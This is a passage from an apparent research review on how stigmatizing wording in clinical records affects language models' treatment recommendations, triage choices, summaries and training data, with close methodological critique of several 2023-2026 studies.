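To show inheritance, researchers would need to change the tone of the training notes and as little else as possible. They could take one general model and continue its pretraining separately on three versions of the same hospital's notes:

- the original notes
- neutralized notes, in which someone has rewritten each stigmatizing sentence but kept its facts
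- randomly trimmed notes, which have lost as much text as the rewriting removed, but from sentences chosen at random.

The trimmed version is included as a control because rewriting usually loses some text and detail. If the model trained on neutralized notes behaved better than the one trained on the originals, the reason might be the missing text rather than the kinder tone. Comparing it with a model trained on the trimmed notes would show whether the missing text was the reason.

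The researchers would then give all three models, and the general model they came from, the same new, neutrally worded records, each in versions that differ only in the patient's race or sex. They could compare the treatments the models recommend and the probabilities the models assign to "refused" and "declined".

| Result on neutrally worded test records | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the model trained on neutralized notes is less biased than the one trained on the originals | The bias came from the tone of the notes |
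| The models trained on neutralized and trimmed notes are both less biased, and equally so | The amount of text matters, not its tone |
| All three trained models are equally biased, and more so than the general model | The bias came from facts or decisions in the notes |
| All four models are equally biased | The bias came from general text |

The results could well be mixed, since a bias can have more than one source. If a language model rewrites the notes, there is also a confound, because the neutralized notes will contain that model's phrasing as well as a kinder tone. The researchers could control for this by having the same model paraphrase an equal number of harmless sentences in the original notes.

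The effect might also be small, because most notes contain no stigmatizing language. To distinguish a 10% rate of some harmful recommendation from an 11% rate, researchers would need about 15,000 test records for each model, or fewer if they compared the models' answers record by record. They would also have to train each version several times, because two training runs on identical text can produce slightly different models. Such a study is feasible. Ronaghi and colleagues have already continued the pretraining of a large model on slightly more notes than MIMIC-IV has discharge summaries.

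No study appears to have run this experiment on a large generative model. *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) notes that research on fairer training has focused on the final task and paid relatively little attention to the pretraining text. Guerra-Adames and colleagues came closest, but they neutralized sex instead of tone. They also did this while training the model for a single task, and they had no randomly trimmed version for comparison.

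## How models respond to stigmatizing notes they are given to read

Retraining a model on rewritten records is slow and expensive, but anyone can give a finished model two versions of a note and compare its answers. Such tests measure how the wording of a note affects a model's answers, but not whether the model learned stigma from its training data. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang and colleagues ran them on nine models released between April 2025 and March 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and several Chinese open models.

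### Four patients, fifteen versions

Clinicians wrote neutral notes for four patients, one each with sickle cell disease, obesity with knee pain, cirrhosis, and fibromyalgia (widespread pain that no blood test or scan can confirm). They also wrote up to 21 stigmatizing substitutions for each note, seven each for doubt, blame and maligning. Some versions of a note contained 1, 4, 7, 14 or 21 substitutions of mixed types, and others 1, 4 or 7 of a single type. Including the neutral note, there were 15 versions, each with 128 variants that changed details such as the patient's name, age, sex and race. Vital signs and laboratory results stayed the same throughout.

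For each note, the model chose one of four treatments, which the researchers scored from 0 to 100:

| Patient | 0 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sickle cell disease, severe pain | Ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller | Morphine 4 mg, or hydromorphone 1 mg | Hydromorphone 4 mg |
| Obesity, knee pain | Continue the current plan | Order an MRI scan, or refer to a surgeon | Do both |
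| Cirrhosis, swollen legs | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also admit him to remove fluid, or also refer him for transplant evaluation | Do all three |
| Fibromyalgia | Stress the importance of following treatment | Also offer pregabalin, or also complete forms for adjustments at work | Do all three |

All nine models recommended less intensive care after reading stigmatizing notes, though some barely changed their answers for some patients. A single stigmatizing substitution produced a statistically significant change, and the effect grew with more substitutions. Expressions of doubt in the notes reduced recommended treatment most, while blame and maligning reduced it somewhat less. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, followed by obesity, cirrhosis and sickle cell disease. Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 changed their recommendations most, and GLM-5 changed least.

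Huang and colleagues suggest that fibromyalgia ranked first because its note contains few objective findings to counter the doubt. That is plausible, but each condition has only one case and its own set of treatments, so the ranking may reflect how the researchers wrote the notes. The 128 variants of a note show that a result holds across different names and ages, but they don't test whether it holds across different cases.

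The notes also differ in more than tone. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man missed a refill of his medicine because he now has to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop. The stigmatizing version mentions the journey but doesn't give it as the reason. The neutral fibromyalgia note calls the patient "understandably frustrated", which is sympathetic rather than neutral. The researchers also didn't test the effect of harmless rewording, which Guerra-Adames and colleagues had found can shift a model's triage scores by itself. Rewording probably can't fully explain a drop in care across nine models, but it could explain part of the drop.

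### Asking a model whether it likes the patient

The models also completed a ten-item questionnaire designed to measure clinicians' attitudes towards patients with sickle cell disease, including liking, empathy and respect. Scores fell for every model and every condition, most for Gemini and least for Claude.

These scores are a poor guide to what a model will recommend. Blaming language lowered them most and doubting language least, although doubting language had the largest effect on treatment. The scores fell furthest for the man with sickle cell disease, whose treatment changed least. Huang and colleagues conclude that stigmatizing language degrades a model's underlying representation of the patient even when its treatment decision is fair. But they didn't examine the models' internal calculations. Also, four of the ten questions ask how likely the patient is to exaggerate, ignore advice,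 abuse drugs or manipulate staff. A model that has read "frequently overuses oxycodone" may rate the patient as more likely to abuse drugs simply because the note reports overuse.

### Tone compared with race and sex

Stigmatizing language affected both treatment and attitudes much more than the patient's name, age, sex, race or sexual orientation did. Huang and colleagues infer that current models have become fairly robust to explicit demographic details, and that wording is becoming the main source of bias. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a stigmatizing note could contain 21 changes while a demographic variant changed only a few words.

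A patient's sex can still change a model's advice substantially when it affects the likely diagnosis. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same case of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Huang's team also tested, sent 96.7% of younger men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of women of the same age. At 65 the difference disappeared. The models tended to diagnose the younger women with raised pressure around the brain without a tumour, a condition that mostly affects women of childbearing age. For men, they kept a tumour among the possible diagnoses. Wong's result covers only one set of symptoms, but it shows that a small average effect across four other cases does not establish that models treat men and women alike.

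### Whether less treatment was worse

Huang's scale gives the most points for the most intensive care, which is often what the patient asked for but not always the best treatment.

The transplant referral is the clearest case for more care. The laboratory results in the cirrhosis note give a score of about 16 on MELD, a standard measure of liver disease severity, and doctors usually consider referral from about 15. The man also reports 18 months without alcohol. Admission is more debatable, because he missed his medicines when he had trouble reaching the pharmacy, and having them delivered might be enough, though none of the options includes that. The scale also gives 50 points for either admission or referral, so it can't distinguish a model that omits the referral from one that omits the admission.

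The man with sickle cell disease takes 200 mg of long-acting oxycodone a day, and ketorolac alone would probably leave him in severe pain. A small dose of morphine might not help much more. However, by the second note he is asleep but easy to wake, so a careful doctor could hesitate to give the largest dose of hydromorphone.

Zero points may be a reasonable choice for the knee. The man walks normally and has no significant swelling, and scans of middle-aged knees often show tears that cause no pain. Some doctors would continue with exercise, while others would order the scan because six weeks of physiotherapy hadn't helped. In the fibromyalgia case, the forms could help the man keep his job with little downside, but pregabalin helps only some patients and can cause dizziness and weight gain.

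A neutral note may also make models too generous. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models playing clinicians accepted simulated patients' belief that they had made-up conditions, and changed their diagnoses to match. Xi (2026), in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, reports that the tests and referrals models recommended in 200 cases were associated with 3.2 times the cost of physicians' choices. A stigmatizing note could therefore sometimes move a model closer to what a sensible doctor would do. But if two men have the same knee problem and neither needs a scan, it is unfair to refuse one only to the man whose doctor wrote "insists".

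### Emergency triage with real outcomes

A study by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2026, avoids some of these problems by using what later happened to patients. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), the researchers used emergency department records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC's data. They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival and asked three open models which of the two was more likely to deteriorate and should have priority. Given only neutral clinical information, all three models performed well above chance.

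The researchers then added details such as psychiatric history, drug use and earlier visits. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing a patient as a frequent visitor switched a model's choice away from the patient who later deteriorated in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. These are the highest figures, and the results varied a lot between models, but the frequent visitor label did some harm in every model and at both hospitals. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift, which fits Huang's finding that demographic details had little effect.

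The study also compared stigmatizing and neutral phrasings, and found that the stigmatizing ones did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. This looks like a direct measure of tone, but the examples in UT Southwestern's account change the facts:

| Neutral version | Stigmatizing version | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" | "17 visits in the past 12 months" | The first mentions illnesses and no number of visits, while the second gives the number and no illnesses |
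| "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" | "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" | The first patient is in treatment, while the second injected heroin today |

"17 visits in the past 12 months" is a plain count, which isn't stigmatizing by the definition used here. A fairer test would compare it with "frequent flyer, 17 visits in the past 12 months". A triage nurse also needs to know that a patient injected heroin today, because that raises the risk of an overdose or a bloodstream infection. If the models gave that patient lower priority, they made a medical mistake, whether or not the phrase stigmatized him.

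Real outcomes alone also can't show whether a model was wrong to use an added detail. As Alexander describes the test, the researchers gave the detail to the patient who later deteriorated. Suppose that, among equally ill arrivals, frequent visitors deteriorate less often. A model that gave them slightly lower priority would then be right more often than not, yet this test would count every resulting switch as harm. To tell whether the model was wrong, researchers would need the patients' true visit histories as well as their outcomes.

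Details about a patient's life can also make a model treat the case as more urgent. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) added favourable or unfavourable descriptions on 32 topics to 220 emergency visits and had GPT-4o mini rate their urgency. The ratings differed significantly between the two descriptions for about three-quarters of the topics. GPT-4o mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, which could favour White patients, who arrived that way more often than equally ill Black patients. Some topics shifted the rating in the same direction whether the description was favourable or not. Zhang takes this to mean that the model reacts to words without understanding them, but the study did not test whether an irrelevant sentence might also shift the rating. The descriptions in most pairs also differ in facts,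 such as whether a patient keeps appointments, and not only in wording.

### Longer reasoning and rewriting the note first

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies that do not change the model. For each condition, they tested both remedies on the model with the largest treatment effect: DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama 4 for fibromyalgia.

The first remedy was to have the model reason at length before answering. This reduced the effect on treatment but didn't remove it, and it helped less as the number of stigmatizing phrases grew. It barely helped Gemini when the cirrhosis note contained the most phrases. The researchers had switched reasoning off or to its lowest setting in the main experiment, so its results probably overstate how much these models would change their recommendations with reasoning on.

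The other remedy was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language and then choose a treatment based on its rewrite. This worked less well than reasoning, and neither remedy improved the attitude scores much. Huang and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty recognizing stigmatizing language even though it affects them.

Another possible reason is that the stigmatizing notes leave out facts that the neutral ones contain, and the model was instructed to add nothing to the note. The best honest rewrite of "poorly compliant with hydroxyurea" is something like "has not taken hydroxyurea as prescribed". The model can't add that the man was unable to get his refill, because it never had that information. Even a perfect rewrite could therefore lead to less treatment than the original neutral note.

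Rewriting worked better in an experiment where the text still contained the facts. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had a model retell 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one centred on money and work and the other on family and tradition. Twelve open models made 26% more errors on the patients' versions. Having the models reason and telling them to ignore the patient's voice removed about a fifth of the gap. Having them first rewrite the account as a clinical case removed about half, but they also invented plausible details, which could be dangerous in a real record. These models were much smaller than most of Huang's, and the patients' accounts were not stigmatizing, so the two results don't conflict. Rewriting may help when a model is given an unfamiliar style, but it can do little to recover a reason the note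 leaves out.

### Why a model might react

Huang and colleagues say part of the reaction comes from stigma that models internalized during training, but there are at least three possible explanations, and all could be partly true.

A model doesn't need patient files to learn to be cautious about people because of how they are described, and general text may have taught it what "claims" implies. Outside medicine, models also adjust their trust in people according to how those people are described. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) tested models on an informant with a record of reliable forecasts. Every model gave the informant's claims about nature less weight when the informant credited the forecasts to a spirit instead of a measuring post, although the record was the same.

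A doctor's doubt can also be weak evidence that a patient is exaggerating, since the doctor has met the patient and the model hasn't. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients exaggerate their pain, and that doctors write "claims" about 30% of them and 15% of the others. The word would appear in the notes of 30 patients who exaggerate and 135 who don't, so a reader who sees it should raise the chance of exaggeration from 10% to about 18%, and should still expect the patient to be honest. If doctors write "claims" more readily about Black patients, whether or not they exaggerate, the word is weaker evidence about those patients.

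A model can easily give such evidence too much weight. Seven doubting phrases from one doctor mostly express one opinion. A reader who treated each as a separate observation would raise the chance of exaggeration in this example from 10% to 93%. The effects Huang found grew with the number of phrases, which is consistent with this mistake, although longer lists of complaints also covered more aspects of the patient's behaviour. Some of the phrases, such as the one about the girlfriend's shoes, are not evidence about treatment.

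A model may have learned from institutional records that doctors give less treatment to patients they describe in this way. Outsiders don't know whether any of the nine models were trained on real patient notes. Published research is another possible source. Huang's sickle cell note seems to be adapted from the one in Goddu's 2018 experiment with physicians, and a model's training data may have included accounts of that experiment and its result.

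Different tests could separate these explanations. To test whether a model is weighing evidence, researchers could add the same scan of a torn knee ligament to both versions of the knee note. If it is, whether the man "insists" that his knee hurts should then hardly matter, so a gap that stayed the same size would count against this explanation. Huang's cirrhosis note is already close to such a test, because the examination confirms severe swelling in both versions and the models still recommended less care after the stigmatizing one. However, doubt about the patient's drinking could reasonably affect a transplant decision.

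Researchers could test the influence of general text by using the same verbs in a setting without patients, such as a tenant who "claims" or "reports" that the boiler is broken. If models rated the repair as less urgent after "claims", they would not need medical records to learn this reaction, though such records could still strengthen it.

To test how training on records influences a model, researchers need to compare the same model before and after that training. Ronaghi and colleagues already have both Qwen3.5-9B and a version they trained on family practice notes, and Huang's test notes are public. If the trained version reacted more strongly to the test notes, the extra training would be the likely cause, provided that this version still answered multiple-choice questions as well as the original. To show that the tone of the family practice notes was responsible, researchers would also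 need a third version trained on neutralized notes.

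## How models describe people when they write or summarize records

Hospitals and councils also use models to write notes and summaries, and a busy reader may see only the model's version. A model can repeat a harsh phrase from the record, drop it, or add one of its own. It can also leave out a fact, such as why a patient went without insulin. In studies that counted both omissions and fabrications, models left facts out far more often than they made them up.

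### Summaries of older people's care needs

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used social workers' written portraits of 617 older people from a London council's files. He made a second version of each portrait with the person's sex swapped, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and nothing else changed. Four models then summarized both versions. BART and T5 date from 2019, while Meta and Google released Llama 3 and Gemma in 2024. Each model summarized each version at six different maximum lengths, which gave 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (The press release from the London School of Economics, where Rickman works, gives 29,616 as the number of pairs.)

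Both versions described the same needs, so any consistent difference between the summaries came from the model. Llama 3's wording did not differ significantly between men and women, but Gemma's did:

| What Gemma wrote | Uses in men's summaries | Uses in women's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 15,065 | 14,391 |
| Mental health terms | 3,623 | 3,351 |
| "Unable" | 373 | 276 |
| "Complex" | 167 | 105 |
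| "Disabled" | 18 | 1 |
| "Despite" | 478 | 753 |
| Subjective terms, such as "dirty" and "rude" | 22,153 | 22,143 |

In one pair of summaries, Gemma's version for the man included a hospital admission after a fall and treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. The woman's summary mentioned only "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was independent "despite her limitations". To check whether the models had invented illnesses, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms. He found only 18 cases in which a summary used a term that was missing from the original, so Gemma had mostly left out women's health problems rather than invented men's.

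A woman could be denied care because of how Gemma summarizes her records, even though its summaries of women are not stigmatizing by the definition used here and some are complimentary. Eligibility for care in England depends partly on what a person is unable to do, and Gemma used the word "unable" 35% more often about men. A search for judgemental words would have missed this difference, because the counts of subjective terms were almost identical for men and women. Two programs that score emotional tone did find a difference, but they rated the men's summaries as more negative, so anyone who relied on those scores alone could have concluded that Gemma was biased against men.

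The printed pairs are among the most striking, so they can make the effect look larger than it is. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. The 18 uses of "disabled" could come from as few as three men, because Gemma summarized each portrait six times. Milder wording can also be more informative. In one pair, the man is "a disabled individual" and the woman is "a wheelchair user", which gives a care manager more detail. Rickman also didn't test whether social workers who read the summaries would offer women less help.

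The two older models produced more familiar kinds of stigma. BART added to one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. T5 described a man as reluctant to accept a cream for a rash, and the woman in the matching summary as "verbally and physically abusive". If the file contained both facts, the stigma in the woman's summary came from which one T5 included. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. Chance could explain that difference, but as Rickman points out, a single such sentence could affect how a care worker treats the woman it describes.

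All four were general models that had presumably never seen the council's files, so these differences are not evidence that the models inherited anything from social care records. They are also weak evidence about the models councils use today, since even Gemma and Llama 3 are more than two years old. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is unclear which models.

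Newer models still omit information. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Pro that found omissions in 25 of 100 clinical summaries and invented content in 2. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* warns that AI-assisted notes can lose qualifiers, including uncertainty and the circumstances that provoked a problem. Losing the circumstances can turn a neutral sentence into a blaming one. If a model shortened "No insulin for three weeks, since her supply ran out" to "Off insulin for three weeks", every word would be true, but the next doctor might assume the patient had stopped by choice.

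### Drafts of visit notes

Many clinics now use software that listens to a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then edits and signs. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares 66,297 drafted sections with the signed versions. The notes came from outpatient clinics at the University of California, Irvine, which tried two commercial products between late 2023 and mid-2025.

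The researchers searched both versions for 251 listed terms. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the signed sections. Clinicians added terms to 4,074 sections that had none and removed every term from 2,371 others. Zhou and colleagues conclude that editing by clinicians can add more stigmatizing language than it removes.

That conclusion depends heavily on the list:

| Term | Uses in AI drafts | Uses in signed sections |
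|---|---|---|
| "Control" | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| "Believes" | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| "Declined" | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| "States" | 360 | 1,674 |
| "Apparently" | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| "Refused" | 38 or fewer | 167 |
| "Alcoholic" | 137 | 201 |
| "Demanding" | 139 | 116 |

"Control" makes up a third of all matches in the drafts, and most of its uses are probably about blood pressure or blood sugar. The word list also counts "declined", which guidelines recommend in place of "refused". The overall rates of 21.4% and 24.0% are therefore much too high as estimates of stigmatizing language, and they are not comparable with the rates of 1% or 2% that narrower lists find in ordinary notes.

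The changes clinicians made to the drafts are more informative. "States" and "apparently" account for well over half of the net increase. The added "states" may only be house style, but "apparently" is harder to excuse because it distances the writer from the patient's account. Clinicians also added "refused" 109 times, "unreliable" 13 times and "poor historian" 11 times. These are small numbers in 66,297 sections, but they suggest that clinicians put back a kind of doubt that the drafts mostly lacked.

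The drafts may have lacked language that casts doubt on patients because the software worked from the conversation, and few doctors call a patient a poor historian to her face. The same model might write differently if it were also given the patient's old notes. The study didn't include notes that the same clinicians wrote without AI, so it can't show whether the software made the final record better or worse. It also didn't compare patients by race, sex or insurance.

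Clinicians removed a listed term from only 23.2% of the software's draft sections that contained one. Leaving in "control" is reasonable, but clinicians also removed "alcoholic" only 26 of the 137 times it appeared in the drafts, and they added it 90 times. A clinician's signature is therefore weak evidence that anyone reconsidered the wording.

Transcription software can also introduce false statements into a patient's record. Zhou and colleagues cite a test on simulated visits in which the software's transcripts contained an average of 13.9 errors per note, and about a fifth of those errors reached the note. If the software transcribes "I don't drink" as "I do drink" and the error reaches the note, the record falsely states that the patient drinks, even though its wording is neutral.

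### Stigmatizing terms in models' reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Yang, Gu and colleagues looked for stigmatizing terms in the reasoning of 107 models on 35 tasks based on real clinical data. Yesil Science's *Large Language Models Generate Stigmatizing Language During Reasoning Over Real-World Clinical Data* (2026), a health technology company's summary of the study, reports that such terms appeared in 84.06% of the 3,745 combinations of model and task.

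That figure sounds worse than it is, because a single stigmatizing output is apparently enough for a combination to count. The average rates for different kinds of model were around 2%, although the highest rate for any combination was 33.33%:

| Models compared | Stigma rate | Stigma rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and non-reasoning | 2.35% | 1.70% |
| Open-source and proprietary | 1.97% | 1.60% |
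| Medical and general-purpose | 1.80% | 2.00% |

Reasoning models may score higher simply because they write more, so each output has more chances to contain a listed term. Psychiatrists validated the software that searched for the terms, but when only about one output in fifty is stigmatizing, even a good detector can produce many false positives.

In 19.76% of the combinations, the model's reasoning contained more stigmatizing language than the patient notes it had read, which shows that models sometimes add such terms instead of only repeating them. Yesil Science calls this amplification, but this report uses that word only for comparisons between groups of patients.

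Medical models used stigmatizing terms slightly less than general-purpose models did. If clinical training were the main source of this language, medical models should use it more. But this is only weak evidence against inheritance from clinical records, because most medical models were not trained on patients' notes, and all the models read the same notes during the test and could copy terms from them.

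Yesil Science also claims that stigma makes a model's clinical reasoning worse, citing a correlation of −0.304 between stigma rates and accuracy. That correlation accounts for about 9% of the variation, and weak models may be worse at both medicine and avoiding stigmatizing language. Longer reasoning could also produce both more errors and more stigmatizing terms, without either causing the other. Asking models to reason step by step often lowers their accuracy, according to the American Medical Informatics Association's announcement of a talk on real clinical tasks by Jie Yang of Harvard, apparently the study's senior author.

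A model's reasoning can also reveal prejudice that doesn't appear in its final answer. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models short descriptions of fictional people and asked questions such as whether they would want the person to marry into the family. The models' reasoning contained substantially more stigma than their multiple-choice answers. One model was "probably willing" to accept a woman with depression because her condition was treatable, which implies that a lasting illness would be a reason to reject her.

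The researchers, who work at the online therapy company BetterHelp, found no examples of models treating mental illness as a moral failing, but their clinicians did find assumptions that people were dangerous or incapable. Because the questions called for a social judgement, and writing a discharge summary doesn't, the results can't show how often such assumptions would appear in a record.

### Addiction, and what prompts can change

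Models also use stigmatizing terms when there is no patient record to copy. In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Addiction Medicine*, 14 models answered 60 questions about alcohol, drugs and liver disease, and physicians checked the answers against official language guidelines. According to Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds Large Language Models (LLMs) Use Stigmatizing Language*, 35.4% of the answers contained stigmatizing language. Longer answers were more likely to contain it.

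The guidelines discourage terms ranging from insults such as "junkie" to much milder words such as "alcoholism". Even the two US institutes that issued them, the National Institute on Drug Abuse and the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism, have discouraged terms in their names. Finding such terms in a third of answers therefore doesn't mean that a third of answers insult the patient. *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions* also reports that models used labels such as "addict" more often when the question already contained them, so a harshly worded record would probably lead models to use more of these labels.

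Telling the models which language to use reduced the share of stigmatizing answers from 35.4% to 6.3%, a fall of 82%. Mass General Brigham describes this as an 88% reduction in likelihood, which matches the fall in the odds. In Yang's study, prompts reduced the stigma rate by up to 91.91% without making the models less accurate, though the typical reduction was smaller. Any hospital that uses a model to write notes could add such an instruction now with little effort.

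Prompting a model to use neutral language changes what it writes but doesn't necessarily change how it judges the patient. In Huang's study, models still recommended less treatment after rewriting harsh notes in neutral language. Replacing "addict" with "person with a substance use disorder" also doesn't remove doubt or blame from a record, because these depend less on single words.

A general instruction to be positive could do harm. A model might turn "unable to wash without help" into "benefits from some assistance with washing", which is the mistake Gemma made with women. A safer prompt would ask the model to remove judgements and keep every limitation, symptom and stated reason. Testers should then count both the facts kept and the harsh words removed.

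### When model-written text becomes training data

After doctors sign and copy a model's draft, its phrases can end up in a later model's training text. *The new narrative medicine* reports that DAX Copilot, a commercial note-writing tool, was trained on over 10 million encounters, and asks what will happen as AI writes more of the notes used to train such tools.

Experiments with extreme versions of this loop show a loss of variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* found that rare content disappears when developers train models indiscriminately on other models' output. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) tested this with clinical text by fine-tuning GPT-2 and Qwen3-8B over several generations. Each generation started from the original model and trained only on text written by the previous generation.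 The range of medical terms shrank, and the models became more confident in their own synthetic text. *Clinical Model Autophagy*, a theoretical paper, predicts that records in such a loop will drift towards the average patient.

A real hospital's archive would also keep receiving sentences from people, which limits the drift. Suppose that doctors writing for themselves use "refused" for 30% of patients who turn down treatment. A model drafts some share of the notes, doctors sign its drafts unchanged, and each new model trains on the latest notes. If the model uses "refused" *k* times as often as its training text does, the rate eventually settles at:

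share of notes written by doctors × 30% / (1 − share drafted by the model × *k*)

| Share of notes the model drafts | Model uses "refused" half as often as its training text (*k* = 0.5) | Equally often (*k* = 1) | 20% more often (*k* = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 38% |
| 75% | 12% | 30% | 75% |

The loop doesn't change how common the word is if the model uses it as often as its training text does. If the model uses it even slightly more often, the word can become much more common once the model writes most of the notes. In practice, doctors' own habits would also shift as they read the drafts, so their writing would limit the increase less than this calculation assumes.

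The evidence suggests *k* is usually below 1 for openly harsh words. "Refused" appeared at most 38 times in the Irvine drafts and 167 times in the signed notes, and in four-fifths of Yang's combinations the models used such language no more than the notes they read. Both measures are indirect because neither compares a model's output with its own training text. Prompts would lower *k* further. Insults and open expressions of doubt would therefore probably become rarer over several rounds of training.

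The same process could also remove details that protect patients. A note that a man missed his refill because he had to wheel himself three blocks from the bus stop is at least as unusual as an insult, and a model that drifts towards the typical note could omit both. Stock labels such as "nonadherent" are common enough to survive. The most likely result is a record that sounds kinder than today's but explains less, making it harder to see why a patient went without treatment.

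Differences between groups could grow even as the tone improves. Sorich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had two models invent 36,000 patients across 18 conditions. Compared with US statistics, the share of Black patients for the typical condition was 44 percentage points too high in o3-mini's cases and 31 points too high in DeepSeek-R1's. Both models also exaggerated the share of whichever sex more often has a condition. The study examined who has an illness, not how notes describe patients, but a model could exaggerate the usual description of a group in the same way. If developers trained another model on the invented patients, it would learn from the exaggerated figures.

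No study has followed stigmatizing language from records into a model, into the notes the model writes, and back into training data. To do this, researchers would need to know which sentences in a record a model wrote, and a signed note often doesn't show that. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging AI-influenced records and pausing retraining when there are too many. It says no hospital is known to do this, and warns that documentation software may not expose the information the tags require.

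## Removing, rewriting or labelling the language before training

Before training a model on records, developers can delete stigmatizing language, rewrite it, give it less weight or label it. The most direct test of these methods is *Echoes of Biases*, a 2023 study of intensive care notes. It reports that deleting a list of words made a model almost equally accurate for Black and White patients. But going by the paper's own figures, the model also seems to have missed more of the patients who died.

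### Deleting listed words from intensive care notes

Liu and colleagues trained models to predict from MIMIC-III notes whether a patient would die in hospital. They used 566,597 notes on 32,671 patients, plus a smaller set with only the notes from each patient's first 24 hours in intensive care. They removed 33 words and phrases, such as "refused", "abuser" and "combative", from a copy of the notes and trained the same type of model on each version. They built these models from scratch because existing clinical models had often already been trained on MIMIC-III notes that included those words.

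In a third version, the researchers deleted the words only from notes by "central" clinicians. They linked clinicians who had treated the same patients, giving more weight to links between those who shared more patients. They counted a clinician as central if the total weight of their links was above average, which was true of 1,022 of the 1,492 clinicians.

Each F1 score below averages the model's performance on patients who died and patients who survived. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy, recall and the share of notes about patients who died.

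| Training notes | F1, all patients | F1, White | F1, Black | Notes on dying patients that the model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay, original | 64.68 | 64.08 | 63.39 | 46% |
| Whole stay, all listed words deleted | 66.36 | 65.91 | 66.15 | 34% |
| Whole stay, central clinicians' words deleted | 66.81 | 66.35 | 68.27 | 30% |
| First 24 hours, original | 64.16 | 64.11 | 61.14 | 28% |
| First 24 hours, all listed words deleted | 64.13 | 63.78 | 63.73 | 25% |
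| First 24 hours, central clinicians' words deleted | 64.50 | 64.04 | 68.71 | 30% |

In the 24-hour notes, deleting all the listed words reduced the gap between White and Black patients from 2.97 points to 0.05. But by the same kind of calculation, both before and after the deletion, the model flagged about 25% of the notes on Black patients who died. For White patients who died, the share fell from about 29% to 24%. The F1 score for Black patients rose because the model raised fewer false alarms.

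Deletion had a larger drawback in the notes from the whole stay. F1 rose for both groups, but recall, the share of dying patients' notes that the model flagged, fell from 46% to 34%. Liu and colleagues warn that a drop in recall is dangerous in medical prediction. The model flagged a note only if it put the chance of death above 50%, so deletion may simply have lowered its estimates overall. Comparing the versions at thresholds that produce the same number of flags would help show whether deletion made the model any better at distinguishing patients who died from those who survived.

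Liu and colleagues recommend deleting only the central clinicians' words, which gave the best overall F1 in both sets. But in the 24-hour notes, this left a gap of 4.67 points in Black patients' favour, larger than the original gap against them. The 24-hour figures for this method may contain a misprint. They imply that 4.7% of the Black patients' test notes were about someone who died, compared with 5.5% in the other two 24-hour versions, although the test notes should have been the same.

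### Limits of the test

The list contains words that are often neutral or even complimentary, including "adherence", "compliant" and "narcotics". In intensive care, "compliance" often describes how easily a patient's lungs stretch, and "narcotics" can be drugs the hospital is giving. Liu and colleagues dropped forms of "fail" and "control" from an earlier list after experts told them these words usually describe a patient's condition, as in "cardiac failure", but the same objection applies to several words they kept.

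The paper also gives two different totals for the notes containing a listed word. One table lists 121,765 (21.5% of all notes), but the breakdown by type of note adds up to 38,198 (6.7%). *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, the source of the list, found stigmatizing language in 2.5% of admission notes. Most of the matches in the intensive care notes concerned substance use, so the experiment partly tested the effect of giving a model less information about patients' drug and alcohol problems.

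The training experiment had no control in which the researchers deleted the same number of random words, but they did use one when they deleted words only from the test notes. In that test, removing the listed words from dying patients' notes that contained them raised the share the model flagged from 57.3% to 58.3%, while removing random words left it at about 57.2%. This is some evidence that the listed words mislead an already trained model, but the effect is small.

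The results by race also come from few patients. If Black patients make up the same share of deaths as of notes, about 7%, the 24-hour set includes roughly 200 Black patients who died. Only part of that set was available for testing. The paper reports no repeated training runs or confidence intervals, so chance could explain some of the differences.

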